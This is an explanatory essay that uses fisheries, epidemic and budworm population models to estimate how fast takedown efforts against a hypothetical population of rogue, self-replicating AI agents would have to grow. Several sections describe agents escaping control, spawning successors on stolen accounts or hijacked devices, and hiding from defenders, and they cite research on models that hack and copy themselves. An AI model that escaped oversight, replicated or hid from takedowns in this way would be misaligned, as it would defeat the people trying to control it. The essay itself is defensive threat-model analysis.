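# When a constant removal effort stops holding a population down, and how fast defence against rogue AI would have to grow

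## What it takes to hold a growing population down

Population suppression is the continued removal of members of a growing population to keep it small. Health services suppress infections, pest controllers suppress rats and mosquitoes, and fishing fleets suppress fish, usually unintentionally. Suppression works only if members are removed at least as fast as the population grows. If a population grows at 40% a month and somebody removes it at 50% a month, it shrinks. If growth then rises above 50% while removal stays the same, the population starts to grow again.

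Both percentages are continuous rates. Growth and removal happen at the same time, each in proportion to the current population, like continuously compounded interest, so the net rate is growth minus removal. With growth at 40% and removal at 50%, the net rate is −10% a month, and a population of 1,000 falls to about 905 after a month and about 300 after a year. With growth at 60% and removal still at 50%, the net rate is +10% a month, and a population of 1,000 grows to about 3,300 in a year.

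Subtracting the removal rate from the growth rate gives the wrong answer when removal happens all at once. Suppose 1,000 animals become 1,400 over a month and a trapper then takes half of them. That leaves 700, and growth would have to exceed 100% a month for the population to increase despite the trapping. A continuous removal rate of 50% a month is weaker, because even with no births it would leave 61% of the population after a month. So a claim that a programme "removes half of them every month" means little unless we know whether it removes half at once or removes animals continuously at a rate of 50% a month.

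### Growth, effort and removal

No population keeps up its early pace for ever. Fish run short of food, and an infection runs short of people who can still catch it. The simplest description of this is logistic growth, which needs only two numbers. The growth rate, r, is how fast the population grows per head when it is small and nobody removes it, births minus natural losses. The carrying capacity, K, is the size at which an unremoved population stops growing because resources have run out. If N is the current size, then in each unit of time the population adds

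rN(1 − N/K).

The bracket reduces the per-head growth rate as the population grows. It is close to 1 when N is much smaller than K, so a small population grows at nearly the full rate r. It falls to a half when N reaches half of K, and to zero when N reaches K.

In QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online economics lecture, r is 0.5 a year and K is 1,000 tonnes of fish. A stock of 100 tonnes then grows by 45 tonnes a year, a stock of 500 tonnes by 125, and a stock of 900 tonnes by 45. The growth rate is 45% a year at 100 tonnes and 5% at 900. The further someone trying to get rid of the fish reduces the stock, the faster each remaining tonne replaces itself.

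Removal also depends on two numbers, effort and effectiveness. Effort, E, is what the remover puts in, such as boat-days at sea. Effectiveness, q, is the share of the population that one unit of effort removes per unit of time (fisheries scientists call it catchability). The removal rate is their product, qE. QuantEcon sets q at 0.01, so a fleet that puts in 20 boat-days a year removes fish at a rate of 20% of the stock per year. If the stock starts at its full size of 1,000 tonnes, the fleet at first catches 200 tonnes a year. A full stock doesn't grow, so the catch shrinks it. As the stock falls, growth picks up and the catch declines. The stock settles at 600 tonnes, where growth and catch are both 120 tonnes a year.

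A fleet that put in 60 boat-days would remove fish at a rate of 60% a year, which is faster than the stock can grow even at its best. The catch would then exceed growth at every stock size, and the stock would shrink towards zero. The threshold between the two outcomes is 50 boat-days, where the removal rate equals r.

The same calculation works for an infection. As an invented example, say each infectious person infects others at a rate of 0.3 a day and recovers at a rate of 0.1 a day. New infections count as births and recoveries as natural losses, so r is 0.2, or 20% a day. (If people can catch the infection again as soon as they recover, its spread follows the logistic equation exactly, with K at two-thirds of the population.) Removal means finding an infectious person and isolating them. If one contact tracer finds 0.25% of the infectious people per day, 100 tracers remove them at 25%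 a day, and cases fall by 5% a day.

Suppose a more contagious strain raises the infection rate from 0.3 to 0.4 while the recovery rate stays the same. Then r rises from 20% to 30% a day, and cases grow by 5% a day even with the same 100 tracers. A one-third increase in births raises the growth rate by half because the growth rate is births minus natural losses, and natural losses have not changed.

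Both examples assume that a unit of effort removes the same share of the population, however large the population is. This is a fair assumption for a trawler in a well-stocked sea, but less so for a contact tracer, who can make only so many phone calls in a day.

### Three things a remover might want

It takes quite different amounts of effort to eliminate a population, keep it small enough to live with, or only slow its growth.

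Eradication is the most ambitious goal. The International Task Force for Disease Eradication defined it in 1993 as a deliberate reduction of a disease to zero worldwide that removes the need for further control measures (quoted in *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication*). Eradication is attractive because the effort can eventually stop. Until then, the removal rate has to exceed the growth rate everywhere, which can take a very long time if the gap is narrow. With a growth rate of 40% a month and a removal rate of 50%, a population of 10,000 takes nearly eight years to fall to one. Raising the removal rate to 80% shortens this to under two years.

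People have deliberately eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, in 1977, according to *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*. Campaigns to eradicate malaria, hookworm and yellow fever failed.

Epidemiologists use "elimination" to mean reaching zero in one country or region, as distinct from worldwide eradication. The difference matters because of reseeding, the continued arrival of new individuals from outside the suppressed population. A 1982 conference report, which *How absolute is zero?* identifies as the first official text to separate the two words, described elimination as reversible if the disease is imported from other areas. A country that has eliminated malaria while its neighbours have not may well have to keep paying people to look for cases.

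Most programmes accept some remaining cases. *Measuring malaria endemicity from intense to interrupted transmission* defines control as deliberately reducing disease to a locally acceptable and manageable level, which people must then maintain. Sometimes the acceptable level is a political choice, such as the target of fewer than one case of leprosy per 10,000 people that *Towards the endgame and beyond* cites.

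A population that is suppressed but not eradicated settles at a size called its endemic level, such as the 600 tonnes of fish above. The removal rate is lower than r, so the population stops growing only once crowding has slowed its growth enough for removal to keep pace. Removal must continue indefinitely to hold the population at that level. The endemic level also depends on K as much as on the remover. Holding a population to a tenth of its carrying capacity is a fine outcome if K is a thousand, but possibly a dreadful one if K is a hundred million.

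Removal that is too slow to stop a population growing can still delay its growth. A population that grows at 60% a month doubles in about five weeks. With removal at 50% a month, it takes about seven months to double. That delay may well be worthwhile if a vaccine or a software fix is on its way. If neither arrives, the population keeps growing until it reaches its endemic level, which with these rates is a sixth of K. Whether the programme counts as control or as a slow defeat depends on whether a population of that size is tolerable.

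### The same threshold from the other side

Much of this mathematics comes from fisheries management, where a large part of the job is preventing collapse, when fishing reduces a stock to almost nothing. QuantEcon cites the collapses of the Peruvian anchovy in the 1970s and the Atlantic cod off Newfoundland in 1992, both of which happened while managers were aiming for the largest catch the stock could supposedly sustain. In the worked example, that catch is 125 tonnes a year and takes 25 boat-days. Eliminating the stock takes 50, so people running a suppression programme with the same numbers would want to be well above that.

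The more dangerous error in estimating a population's growth rate, r, depends on whether the aim is to preserve the population or suppress it. A fisheries manager who overestimates r will allow too much fishing and may lose the stock, so a cautious manager uses a low estimate. A suppression programme that overestimates r spends more than it needs to, but one that underestimates r may fail to hold the population down, so a cautious programme uses a high estimate.

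Boats off the Pacific coast of the United States fished lingcod above the sustainable level for nearly three decades from the early 1970s, and by 1993 the stock was down to about 27% of the size that supports the largest catch. Managers cut catches sharply in 1999, and by 2004 the stock had grown back past the size that supports the largest catch, helped, as QuantEcon points out, by an unusually good breeding year in 1999. The recovery was a success for the fishery, but for someone trying to suppress lingcod, it would mean that about five years of lighter fishing had reversed nearly thirty years of heavy removal.

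### What a rogue AI population would be

A rogue AI population would consist of running AI agents that are outside anyone's control and can obtain computing power and start more agents. AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of the environments meant to contain them, but Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still classifies full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

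To apply the arithmetic, one has to know what to count. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count active AI systems rather than machines or processes. A copied file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) doesn't count until it is running and can help add more systems. A controlling agent and the subagents it directs count as one if they act as one. A birth is therefore a new running agent that can help add more. It might run on a stolen account with an AI provider, or use a freely downloadable model on a hijacked computer. It need not be a copy, since the population could also recruit an AI system that somebody else had already started.

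Crawley and Tanaka count all losses in one figure, whether an agent exhausts its computing budget, loses its access, or is detected and shut down by a defender. To analyse suppression, it is better to split that figure. Natural losses, such as an account expiring or an owner replacing a machine for an unrelated reason, lower r. Takedowns by defenders count as removal and belong in qE.

| | Fish stock | Infection | Rogue AI population |
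|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | Spawning and growth | A new infection | A new running agent |
| Natural loss | Death from age or predators | Recovery or death | An account or machine lost for unrelated reasons |
| Removal | Catch | Isolation | Takedown |
| Effort | Boat-days | Tracing staff | Money and computing power spent on takedowns |
| Limit behind K | Food and space | People who can still catch it | Computing power within reach |

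Unlike fish, which breed at much the same rate from year to year, a rogue AI population might reproduce faster over time, because better models would keep becoming available and agents could start their successors on them. Suppose each agent tries once a week to start another and succeeds 20% of the time, while natural losses run at 5% a week. Then r is roughly 15% a week, and defenders who remove 25% of agents a week shrink the population by about 10% a week. If a better model raises the success rate to 40%, r rises to about 35%, and the population grows despite the same removal effort.

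These figures are invented, but large jumps in success rates are plausible. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that the share of successful attempts rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart, though the targets were deliberately easy.

Effectiveness, q, could also change. Agents that run on better models might hide better, which would lower q and the removal rate even if defenders spent as much as before. But defenders can also use better models to find agents, which would raise q. It is not obvious which effect would be larger.

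Defenders also could not count on the logistic equation to slow growth early on. While the population is small relative to the computing power within its reach, N/K is close to zero and the agents multiply at nearly the full rate r. That rate could be high. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, think that small models may be months away from copying themselves between household devices, with a doubling time of days and no central point to shut off. A population that doubled every week would have a continuous growth rate of about 300% a month, far above the 40% at the start of this section.

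Eradication in the strict sense may also be out of reach. As long as capable models are free to download, somebody can release a new agent after defenders have taken down the last one. Defenders would then have to keep working even after reaching zero, like a country that has eliminated malaria but whose neighbours still have it.

So a defence that works today could fail later just because it stayed the same while the models improved. How fast would defenders' effort have to grow to keep such a population suppressed?

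## Working out the threshold when effort or catch is fixed

How fast effort has to grow depends on where the threshold lies, and that depends on how removals change with the size of the population. Fisheries scientists use two standard cases, fixed effort and fixed catch. A fleet on fixed effort spends the same number of boat-days fishing every month, so it catches the same share of the fish, and its catch shrinks along with the stock. A fleet on a fixed catch takes the same amount of fish every month, however many are left. Either fleet can wipe out a stock, but they lose that ability at different growth rates and fail in different ways.

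Economists call the fixed-effort case the Gordon-Schaefer model. In 1951 the Canadian economist Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, where lobster catches had not risen for years although the numbers of fishermen and traps had. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) blamed common ownership, because when anyone may fish, boats keep joining until nobody makes a profit. The biology came from *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations*, in which the American biologist Milner Schaefer (1954) worked out how fishing affects a population that grows logistically.

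In *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) concluded from both men's letters that Schaefer built on Gordon's work, contrary to the usual account that Gordon added costs and prices to Schaefer's equation. Gordon's equations described only the end state, not change over time, and he apparently didn't know of Schaefer's work when he wrote them. Schaefer combined Gordon's economics with his own population equation in 1957. The classic textbook is Clark's *Mathematical Bioeconomics* (2010, first published in 1976).

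### Fixed effort

With fixed effort, the population changes at the rate

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − qEN.

The first term is logistic growth and the second is removal. The population stops changing when the two are equal. That happens when N is zero, and it can also happen at a larger size, which we find by dividing both terms by N:

r(1 − N/K) = qE.

The left side is the growth rate per head after crowding has slowed it, and the right side is the removal rate. Solving for N gives the endemic level:

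N = K(1 − qE/r).

This is above zero only if r is greater than qE, so the threshold is r = qE. Whatever its starting size, the population dies out if r is below qE and settles at the endemic level if r is above it.

IIT Kanpur's *Constant effort harvesting model* rearranges the equation to show that, above the threshold, a population under fixed effort still grows logistically, but with a growth rate of r − qE instead of r and the endemic level in place of K. We can therefore work out how quickly suppression fails as well as where the population ends up. The table gives both for a removal rate of 50% a month and a carrying capacity of 10,000.

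| Growth rate (r) per month | Endemic level, share of K | Endemic level, number | Doubling time while small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | Shrinks |
| 55% | 9% | 909 | 14 months |
| 60% | 17% | 1,667 | 7 months |
| 75% | 33% | 3,333 | 2.8 months |
| 100% | 50% | 5,000 | 1.4 months |

As the growth rate r passes 50%, the endemic level climbs continuously from zero, so in that sense fixed effort fails gradually. The climb is steepest just past the threshold, where each extra percentage point of growth adds about 2% of K. When r reaches 100%, an extra point adds only 0.5% of K.

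The population also takes a long time to reach a low endemic level. If it starts at 100 with a growth rate of 55%, it needs about three and a half years to get halfway to an endemic level of 909. With a growth rate of 100%, it gets halfway to 5,000 in eight months. The population may therefore rise only slowly for a year or more after a programme crosses its threshold, even though the programme can no longer eradicate it.

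The safety margin, qE/r, is the removal rate divided by the growth rate, and it measures how far a programme is from this point. It is 1.25 when r is 40% in the table, and suppression fails when it falls to 1. Below 1, the endemic level is K(1 − qE/r), so the population settles at a tenth of K when the safety margin is 0.9 and at half of K when it is 0.5.

The threshold does not depend on the carrying capacity, K, but the endemic level above the threshold is proportional to K. If K were a million instead of 10,000, a removal rate of 50% a month would still eradicate any population that grew at 40%. At a growth rate of 55%, the endemic level would be about 91,000 instead of 909.

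All of this depends on strong assumptions. FAO's *Bioeconomic Models*, a manual from the United Nations' food agency, lists constant carrying capacity and constant fishing technology among them, and warns that q often changes over time because boats and gear improve. *Optimal fishing effort for commercial catfish (Clarias gariepinus) fishery*, which applies the model to Lake Malawi, also assumes that no fish arrive from elsewhere, which rules out reseeding.

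### Why the number of removals is a poor guide

The fishing industry cares about the catch, which at the endemic level is qE times N. Fishing harder raises the catch at first, because the boats take a larger share of the stock, but eventually lowers it, because so few fish are left. The catch peaks at rK/4, when the removal rate is half of r and the stock is half of K. Fisheries scientists call this peak the maximum sustainable yield. In QuantEcon's fishery, it is 125 tonnes a year, caught with 25 boat-days.

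Defenders trying to suppress a population have no reason to maximise their catch, but they might easily report it as a measure of success. Suppose a population has a growth rate of 100% a month and a carrying capacity of 10,000. Defenders with a removal rate of 10% a month hold it at 9,000 and remove 900 a month. Defenders with a removal rate of 90% hold it at 1,000 and also remove 900 a month. Pollock makes the same point about boats in the lecture notes *Fisheries*: a fleet can land a given catch with little effort from a large stock or with a lot of effort from a depleted one. So "we took down 900 agents last month" could describe a programme that is close to eliminating the population or one that is barely reducing it.

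### Fixed catch

If the remover takes H individuals a month regardless of how many there are, the equation becomes

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H.

Growth now has to beat a fixed number instead of a fixed share. The population adds most individuals when it is at half its carrying capacity, where N = K/2 and growth is

r × K/2 × (1 − 1/2) = rK/4.

If H is larger than rK/4, removals exceed growth at every population size, and the population falls to zero whatever its starting size. This threshold is also the maximum sustainable yield.

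If H is smaller, growth and removals are equal at two sizes. Setting the equation to zero gives a quadratic in N, and its solutions are

N = (K/2) × (1 ± √(1 − 4H/(rK))).

Between these two sizes, growth exceeds removals and the population rises to the upper one. Above the upper size, crowding slows growth and the population falls back to that size. Below the lower size, too few individuals are left to replace the H that the remover takes, and the population dies out. The lower size is a break-out size, because a population that gets above it escapes control even though the remover is doing as much as before.

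If the carrying capacity is 10,000 and the growth rate is 40% a month, the population can add at most 1,000 a month, so a team that removes 1,100 a month eliminates it from any starting size. Starting from 10,000, this takes 40 months. The population takes nearly 18 of those months to fall from 6,000 to 4,000, because growth there almost matches removal and the net decline is little more than 100 a month. A manager might well conclude halfway through that the programme had stalled, and cancel it shortly before the decline sped up.

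At a growth rate of 50%, the population can grow by at most 1,250 a month, which is more than the team removes. Growth now equals removal at two sizes, about 3,270 and 6,730. A population of 3,000 still dies out, but one of 3,500 grows until it settles near 6,730.

The change between these outcomes is abrupt. With these numbers, the threshold growth rate is 44%. At 43%, the team eventually eliminates even a population that starts at its full 10,000. At 45%, that population settles at about 5,750, or 57% of K. Under fixed effort, a growth rate one percentage point above the threshold would leave the population at 2% of K.

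A population that is already small can escape just as suddenly if growth speeds up. At a growth rate of 50%, a population of 3,000 shrinks by 50 a month. If the rate rises to 55%, the break-out size drops from 3,270 to about 2,760. The population of 3,000 is now above that size and starts to grow, by 55 a month at first, toward more than 7,200. Until that month, the totals would have shown a slow but steady decline.

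In a fishery, crossing the threshold causes a sudden collapse instead of a sudden escape. When the catch is just below the maximum sustainable yield, the stock still has a stable size, but it will collapse if it falls slightly below that size. XYZ Homework's *Differential Equations, Interactive Edition* notes that such a fishery appears to be working, although one bad season can make it collapse.

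### What carrying capacity and bad estimates do to a fixed catch

The carrying capacity, K, matters far more under a fixed catch than under fixed effort, because it is part of the threshold. Suppose the growth rate stays at 40% a month, the team still removes 1,100, and K doubles to 20,000. The population can now add up to 2,000 a month, so a large population that the team would have eliminated at the old capacity settles at about 16,700.

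K hardly matters while the population is still small. Crowding has not begun to slow growth, so the population adds about rN a month, and the team can shrink it only if N is below roughly H/r. At a growth rate of 40% a month, that is 2,750 individuals, compared with an exact break-out size of about 2,760 if K is a million. If a population of AI agents doubled every week, it would have a growth rate of about 300% a month, and a team that could close 1,100 cases a month would have to start before there were about 370 agents.

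A fixed catch also leaves less room for error in estimating r and K. *Harvest Models*, a spreadsheet exercise for ecology students, covers what happens when managers misjudge either one, and whether a safety margin would protect them. Say our team believes that r is 40% and K is 10,000, and sets H at 1,100, 10% above the threshold. If r and K are both just 5% higher than the team believes, the true threshold is 1,102.5, and a large population survives. Under fixed effort, a removal rate 10% above the estimated growth rate would have been enough, because the threshold doesn't depend on K.

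Random variation widens the difference between fixed effort and fixed catch. QuantEcon simulated 2,000 fisheries under each rule for 100 years, with growth that varied randomly from year to year. Both rules aimed at the maximum sustainable yield, and every stock started at half its carrying capacity. None of the fixed-effort fisheries collapsed, but 68.5% of the fixed-catch ones did. After a bad year, a fleet on fixed effort catches less and the stock recovers, while a fleet on a fixed catch still takes 125 tonnes, more than the reduced stock can replace.

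That recovery works against anyone trying to eliminate the population. With fixed effort below the threshold removal rate, the population grows back after a lucky month. With a fixed catch, the same lucky month can lead to elimination if it pushes the population below the break-out size, but an unlucky month can let the population escape. In a simulation where the catch exactly equals the maximum sustainable yield, luck mostly favours the remover, but defenders who face a rising growth rate shouldn't count on their catch continuing to match that yield.

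I would also be wary of the last stage of elimination in this model.

In the equation, the team removes 1,100 a month even when only 1,200 are left, which is more than 90% of them. They get harder to find as they become rarer. In QuantEcon's fishery, catching 125 tonnes takes 25 boat-days from a stock of 500 tonnes, but 125 boat-days from a stock of 100. A team with a fixed budget would probably face this difficulty long before the population reached zero.

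### Telling which model a takedown programme resembles

You can tell fixed effort from a fixed catch by how removals change as the population grows. In *Threshold harvesting as a conservation or exploitation strategy in population management*, Hilker and Liz (2020) plot the share removed against population size. The line is flat under fixed effort, while under a fixed catch the share is high for small populations and falls as they grow.

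Imagine two programmes against rogue AI agents. In one, an AI provider automatically checks every account and finds rogue agents at a rate of 50% a month. In the other, investigators work through reports by hand and close 1,100 cases a month.

| Agents running | Removed by the automatic check | Removed by the investigators | Investigators' removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 1,100 a month | 1,100 a month | 50% |
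| 4,400 | 2,200 a month | 1,100 a month | 25% |
| 8,800 | 4,400 a month | 1,100 a month | 12.5% |

With 2,200 agents running, the programmes look identical. Someone who had records only from a period when the population was steady could not tell them apart, and might assume that the investigators would maintain a rate of 50% if the population quadrupled. To tell them apart, one would need records from times when the population was a different size, and estimates of that size that don't come from the takedowns.

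A simpler clue is a growing backlog of known cases, which suggests that staff time limits the number of removals, as in the fixed-catch model. A takedown count that stays flat while victims report more and more attacks suggests the same. Many programmes are probably a mixture of fixed effort and fixed catch, and these need a separate model in which removals keep pace with the population while it is small and level off once staff are fully occupied.

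### Effort that responds to the population

Few programmes hold effort or catch fixed for long. Governments hire more staff when cases rise and cut budgets when cases fall. This makes suppression more likely to hold if growth speeds up, but it can also make eradication impossible.

Suppose defenders adjust their effort in proportion to the population. They remove 50% a month when there are 1,000 agents, 25% at 500, and 100% at 2,000. The carrying capacity is 10,000. At a growth rate of 40%, the population settles at about 740, whereas a constant removal rate of 50% would have eradicated it. If the growth rate rises to 100%, the population settles at about 1,670, whereas a constant 50% would have let it reach 5,000. Holding the population at 1,670 requires two-thirds more effort than the defenders needed at 1,000 agents.

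Córdova-Lepe, Gutiérrez and Moreno-Gómez (2025), in *The fishing Schaefer model with an adaptive effort law promoting equilibrium*, proved a more general version for fisheries. In their model, effort moves gradually towards the level that would hold the current stock steady. Constant effort above r/q drives the fish extinct, but effort that adapts in this way always leaves some, because it dwindles along with the fish and the removal rate falls below r before the last ones are gone. This is good for a fishery, but it is a problem for a disease programme that loses its funding as cases become rare.

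Paying by the catch has a similar effect. In an example in FAO's manual, fish sell for $60 a tonne and a vessel costs $30,000 a year to run. Vessels stop joining at 578, when the catch only just covers the costs. That leaves about 1.25 million tonnes of fish, out of a carrying capacity of 3.5 million. Fishing the stock out would take more than 900 vessels, and the extra ones would lose money. If defenders paid contractors a flat bounty for each rogue agent, the contractors would stop once the agents were too rare to be worth looking for, so the bounty would have to rise as the population fell.

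Defenders could instead choose a population size they can tolerate and remove everything above it. Hilker and Liz call this threshold harvesting, and they consider it for pest control, where each intervention costs money and people would rather intervene only occasionally. *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets* describes a similar shift in fisheries, from asking how much to catch to asking how large a population to keep. This approach requires knowing the current size of the population, which is hard with fish and would probably be harder with rogue AIs, since they might try to hide.

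Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, derived an extreme version for a fleet that can add or sell boats freely. The fleet fishes as hard as it can when the stock is above the target and stops when it is below. For defenders, this would mean using every available resource until the population was back down to a tolerable size.

The number of removals needed to hold a population at a chosen size rises in proportion to its growth rate, r. With a carrying capacity of 10,000, holding the population at 500 takes 190 removals a month if r is 40% and 475 if r is 100%. If effectiveness stays the same, effort also has to rise two and a half times.

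The defenders may eventually be unable to increase their effort. If they can remove at most 50% a month, they can hold the population at 500 until the growth rate reaches about 53%. Above that rate, their effort is again fixed, this time at its maximum, and the population climbs to the endemic level in the first table.

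## Allowing for limited removal capacity and for groups that grow faster when large

A team of investigators is close to fixed effort while it has few cases, and close to a fixed catch once it has more than it can handle. One formula covers both situations and everything in between:

removals per month = MN/(A + N).

M is the most that the team can remove in a month, and A is the population size at which it removes half of M. If M is 50 and A is 100, the team removes about 4.5 a month from a population of 10, or 45%. It removes 25 from a population of 100, and about 45 from a population of 1,000, which is only 4.5%.

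The formula follows from how staff divide their time. Suppose the team would remove agents at a rate a if it did nothing but search, and that each case takes h months to close. If the team closes C cases in a month, it spends hC of the month closing them and has 1 − hC left for searching. So

C = aN(1 − hC), which gives C = aN/(1 + ahN).

This is the same formula, with M = 1/h and A = 1/(ah). In the example, a is 50% a month and h, the time it takes to close a case, is a fiftieth of a month.

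### The threshold and the break-out size

With this kind of removal, the population changes at the rate

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − MN/(A + N).

Dividing by N shows that growth and removal balance when

r(1 − N/K) = M/(A + N).

When N is close to zero, the left side is r and the right side is M/A. A small population therefore shrinks if r is below M/A and grows if r is above it. This is the same threshold as for fixed effort, with M/A as the removal rate, which is 50% a month in the example.

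But the removal rate falls as the population grows, so a team that can eliminate a small population may be unable to stop a larger one. Multiplying out the balance equation gives a quadratic in N, with the solutions

N = ½ × [(K − A) ± √((K − A)² − 4K(M/r − A))].

When r is below M/A and both solutions exist, the smaller is the break-out size and the larger is the size at which the population settles after it escapes. If the break-out size is far below the carrying capacity, it is roughly M/r − A.

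The table uses a carrying capacity of 10,000. Its third column gives the most reseeding the team can absorb, measured as a steady number of new agents arriving from outside each month. If more arrive, removals can't keep up at any population size below the break-out size, so even a population that starts at zero escapes.

| Growth rate (r) per month | Break-out size | Arrivals the team can absorb per month | Size after break-out |
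|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 422 | 15 | 9,478 |
| 20% | 154 | 7 | 9,746 |
| 30% | 68 | 2.6 | 9,832 |
| 40% | 25 | 0.6 | 9,875 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |

The team loses most of its tolerance for surges well before the growth rate reaches the threshold. At a growth rate of 30%, the safety margin for a small population is still 1.67, but the break-out size is 84% smaller than at 10%. If somebody released 50 agents at once into an otherwise empty environment, the team would eliminate them at a growth rate of 30% but lose control of them at 40%.

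Watching a population of 20 would give little warning of this, because it shrinks at every growth rate in the table up to 40%, though more slowly at higher growth rates.

### Why a break-out is hard to reverse

Suppose there are 200 agents, the growth rate is 10% a month, and the team is reducing the population by about 14 a month. Then a better model raises the growth rate to 30% for six months, until a software fix brings it back to 10%. By then there are about 550 agents, which is above the break-out size of 422. Although the growth rate and staffing are the same as when the population was falling, it now keeps growing, by about 10 a month at first, and eventually settles near 9,480.

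Scientists call this hysteresis, which means that the outcome depends on the population's history as well as on present conditions. The same staff could eliminate the escaped population only if its growth rate fell below 2% a month, although they could have eliminated a small population at any rate below 50%. If the growth rate stayed at 10%, defenders would have to raise M from 50 to more than 255, which means employing over five times as many people.

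Expanding the team before a break-out takes far fewer resources than expanding it afterwards. Doubling the staff doubles M and leaves A unchanged, since each person searches and closes cases as fast as before. At a growth rate of 10%, this raises the break-out size from 422 to about 1,010.

If defenders can improve only one part of the work, the better choice depends on the growth rate. At 10%, closing cases twice as fast raises the break-out size to about 900, whereas searching twice as fast raises it only to about 475. But faster closing doesn't change M/A, so it can't help once growth exceeds 50%. Only faster searching or more staff can raise that threshold.

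### Budworms, birds and trees

Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, ecologists studied this kind of break-out in the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips the needles from fir and spruce trees in eastern North America. According to the course notes *A model of an Outbreak*, the outbreaks of 1910, 1940 and 1970 defoliated 10, 25 and 55 million hectares respectively.

Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, wanted to know how much of this pattern they could explain with a few simple equations. Ludwig wrote the first version after a one-hour lecture that contained no numbers. In it, budworms grow logistically and birds remove them at the rate

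βB²/(α² + B²),

where B is the number of budworms per acre, β is the most that the birds can eat, and α is the density at which they eat half of that. Removals level off because each bird can eat only so much and territorial behaviour limits the number of birds.

Because of the squared terms, the birds, unlike the takedown team, eat only a very small share of a sparse population. They learn to look for budworms only when budworms are common, so they never eradicate them. Growth and removal can balance at three population sizes: a low endemic level that birds maintain, a break-out size, and a high level that only the food supply limits.

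If the growth rate slowly rises, the endemic level and the break-out size move towards each other until they meet and disappear. The budworms then multiply up to the high level. Returning the growth rate to the value that started the outbreak does not end it. If K is 100 times α, the equations imply that the growth rate would have to fall to about 8% of that value before the birds regained control.

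Changes in the forest both start and end a budworm outbreak. Budworms can multiply several hundredfold in a few years, while a tree takes 7 to 10 years to replace its foliage, so Ludwig and colleagues first worked out what the budworms would do in a fixed forest, then let the forest change slowly. A young forest has few branches, and birds search them easily. As the trees grow, the same birds have more branches to search, and eventually they can no longer hold the budworms down, even though neither the birds nor the budworms have changed. The outbreak then destroys so much of the forest that the budworm population collapses.

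The earlier result that carrying capacity doesn't affect the threshold under fixed effort needs qualifying, because K and α can rise together, as they do in a growing forest. If the number of computers that rogue agents could use doubled, and defenders had to search all of them with the same staff, A would double too. With M at 50, the threshold would fall from 50% a month to 25%.

The model may also explain why spraying insecticide in New Brunswick led to what Ludwig and colleagues call a "perpetual outbreak" of budworms. Spraying killed some of the budworms, which kept enough trees alive to feed the rest and prevented the food shortage that would have ended the outbreak.

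*Spruce budworm infestations*, a textbook chapter, calls the model a powerful teaching tool but notes that it is much simpler than the full simulation of the same forest. The model is more useful as evidence that saturating removal can produce sudden outbreaks than for predicting when the next one will come.

### Overloaded health services

Epidemiologists met the same problem with hospital beds and contact tracers. Wang and Ruan (2004), in *Bifurcations in an epidemic model with constant removal rate of the infectives*, studied a health service that treats a constant number of patients per unit of time, which is a fixed catch. *Global analysis of an epidemic model with a constant removal rate* (2008) gives the equation for the number of infectious people, I, as

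dI/dt = λSI − (δ + γ)I − β.

The first term is new infections among the S susceptible people, the second is deaths and recoveries, and β is now the number treated. Wang and Ruan found that the outcome can depend on how many people are infected or susceptible at the start, much as the starting size decides whether a population under a fixed catch dies out or escapes.

Treating a constant number of patients makes little sense when there are fewer patients than beds, so later models changed this assumption. Hu, Ma and Ruan (2012) assumed that treatment rises in proportion to cases until it reaches capacity and then stays constant. Zhang and Liu, whose model is described in a review by Hasan, Hama and Mrakhan (2016), used a smooth curve, rI/(1 + αI). This has the same form as MN/(A + N).

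Limited treatment can produce what epidemiologists call a backward bifurcation. In a simple epidemic model, a disease dies out if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average while cases are rare. With limited treatment, a large epidemic can persist even when that number is below one, because the number is calculated as if everyone were treated promptly. Similarly, at every growth rate between 2% and 50% a month, the takedown team can eliminate a small population, but a large one can sustain itself.

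#### Contact tracing in Germany

The clearest worked example is a model of COVID-19 in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021). It represents a country of 80 million people, with testing and tracing based on Germany's system. Infected people are either in a hidden group, who mix with others as usual, or a traced group, who isolate. Testing and tracing move people from the hidden group to the traced group. Staff reach 66% of each known case's contacts without delay, but they can do this only up to a fixed number of new cases a day.

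In most of the simulations, each hidden case infected 1.8 others on average, and the health service could contain the virus as long as this number stayed below 1.89. Contreras and colleagues then added 4,000 infections from abroad, most of them within a week, to simulate holidaymakers coming home. When the health service had enough tracers for 718 detected cases a day, it contained the surge, although cases took a long time to return to normal. Tracing fell behind and the epidemic kept growing when there were only enough tracers for 470, even though people behaved the same way.

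Repeated smaller surges could overwhelm the larger team. It could cope with a single influx of 3,331 infections, but it lost control after the second when influxes of that size came every six weeks, and after the third when they came every three months.

Contreras and colleagues also simulated a relaxation of restrictions that raised the number of people infected by each hidden case from 1.8 to 2.0, just above the critical value. Cases grew slowly at first, then exceeded tracing capacity after about 100 days and began to climb steeply. Someone who looked only at behaviour in that week would have missed the cause, which was the earlier relaxation.

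Gardner and Kilpatrick (2021), in *Contact tracing efficiency, transmission heterogeneity, and accelerating COVID-19 epidemics*, calculated how the share of contacts that tracers reach falls as cases rise. They assumed 15 tracers for 100,000 people, a standard that an association of American health officials suggested. If each tracer reaches 12 contacts a day and each case has 10 contacts, the team can fully trace 18 cases a day. At 36 cases a day it reaches half of the contacts, and at 180 it reaches a tenth.

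They then compared this team with one of 1,500 tracers. In both epidemics, each case initially infected 1.35 others, so neither team could stop the spread, but the large team kept slowing it. The two programmes would have looked equally effective in an evaluation during the first weeks, but by the end 53% of people had escaped infection with the large team and only 14% with the small one.

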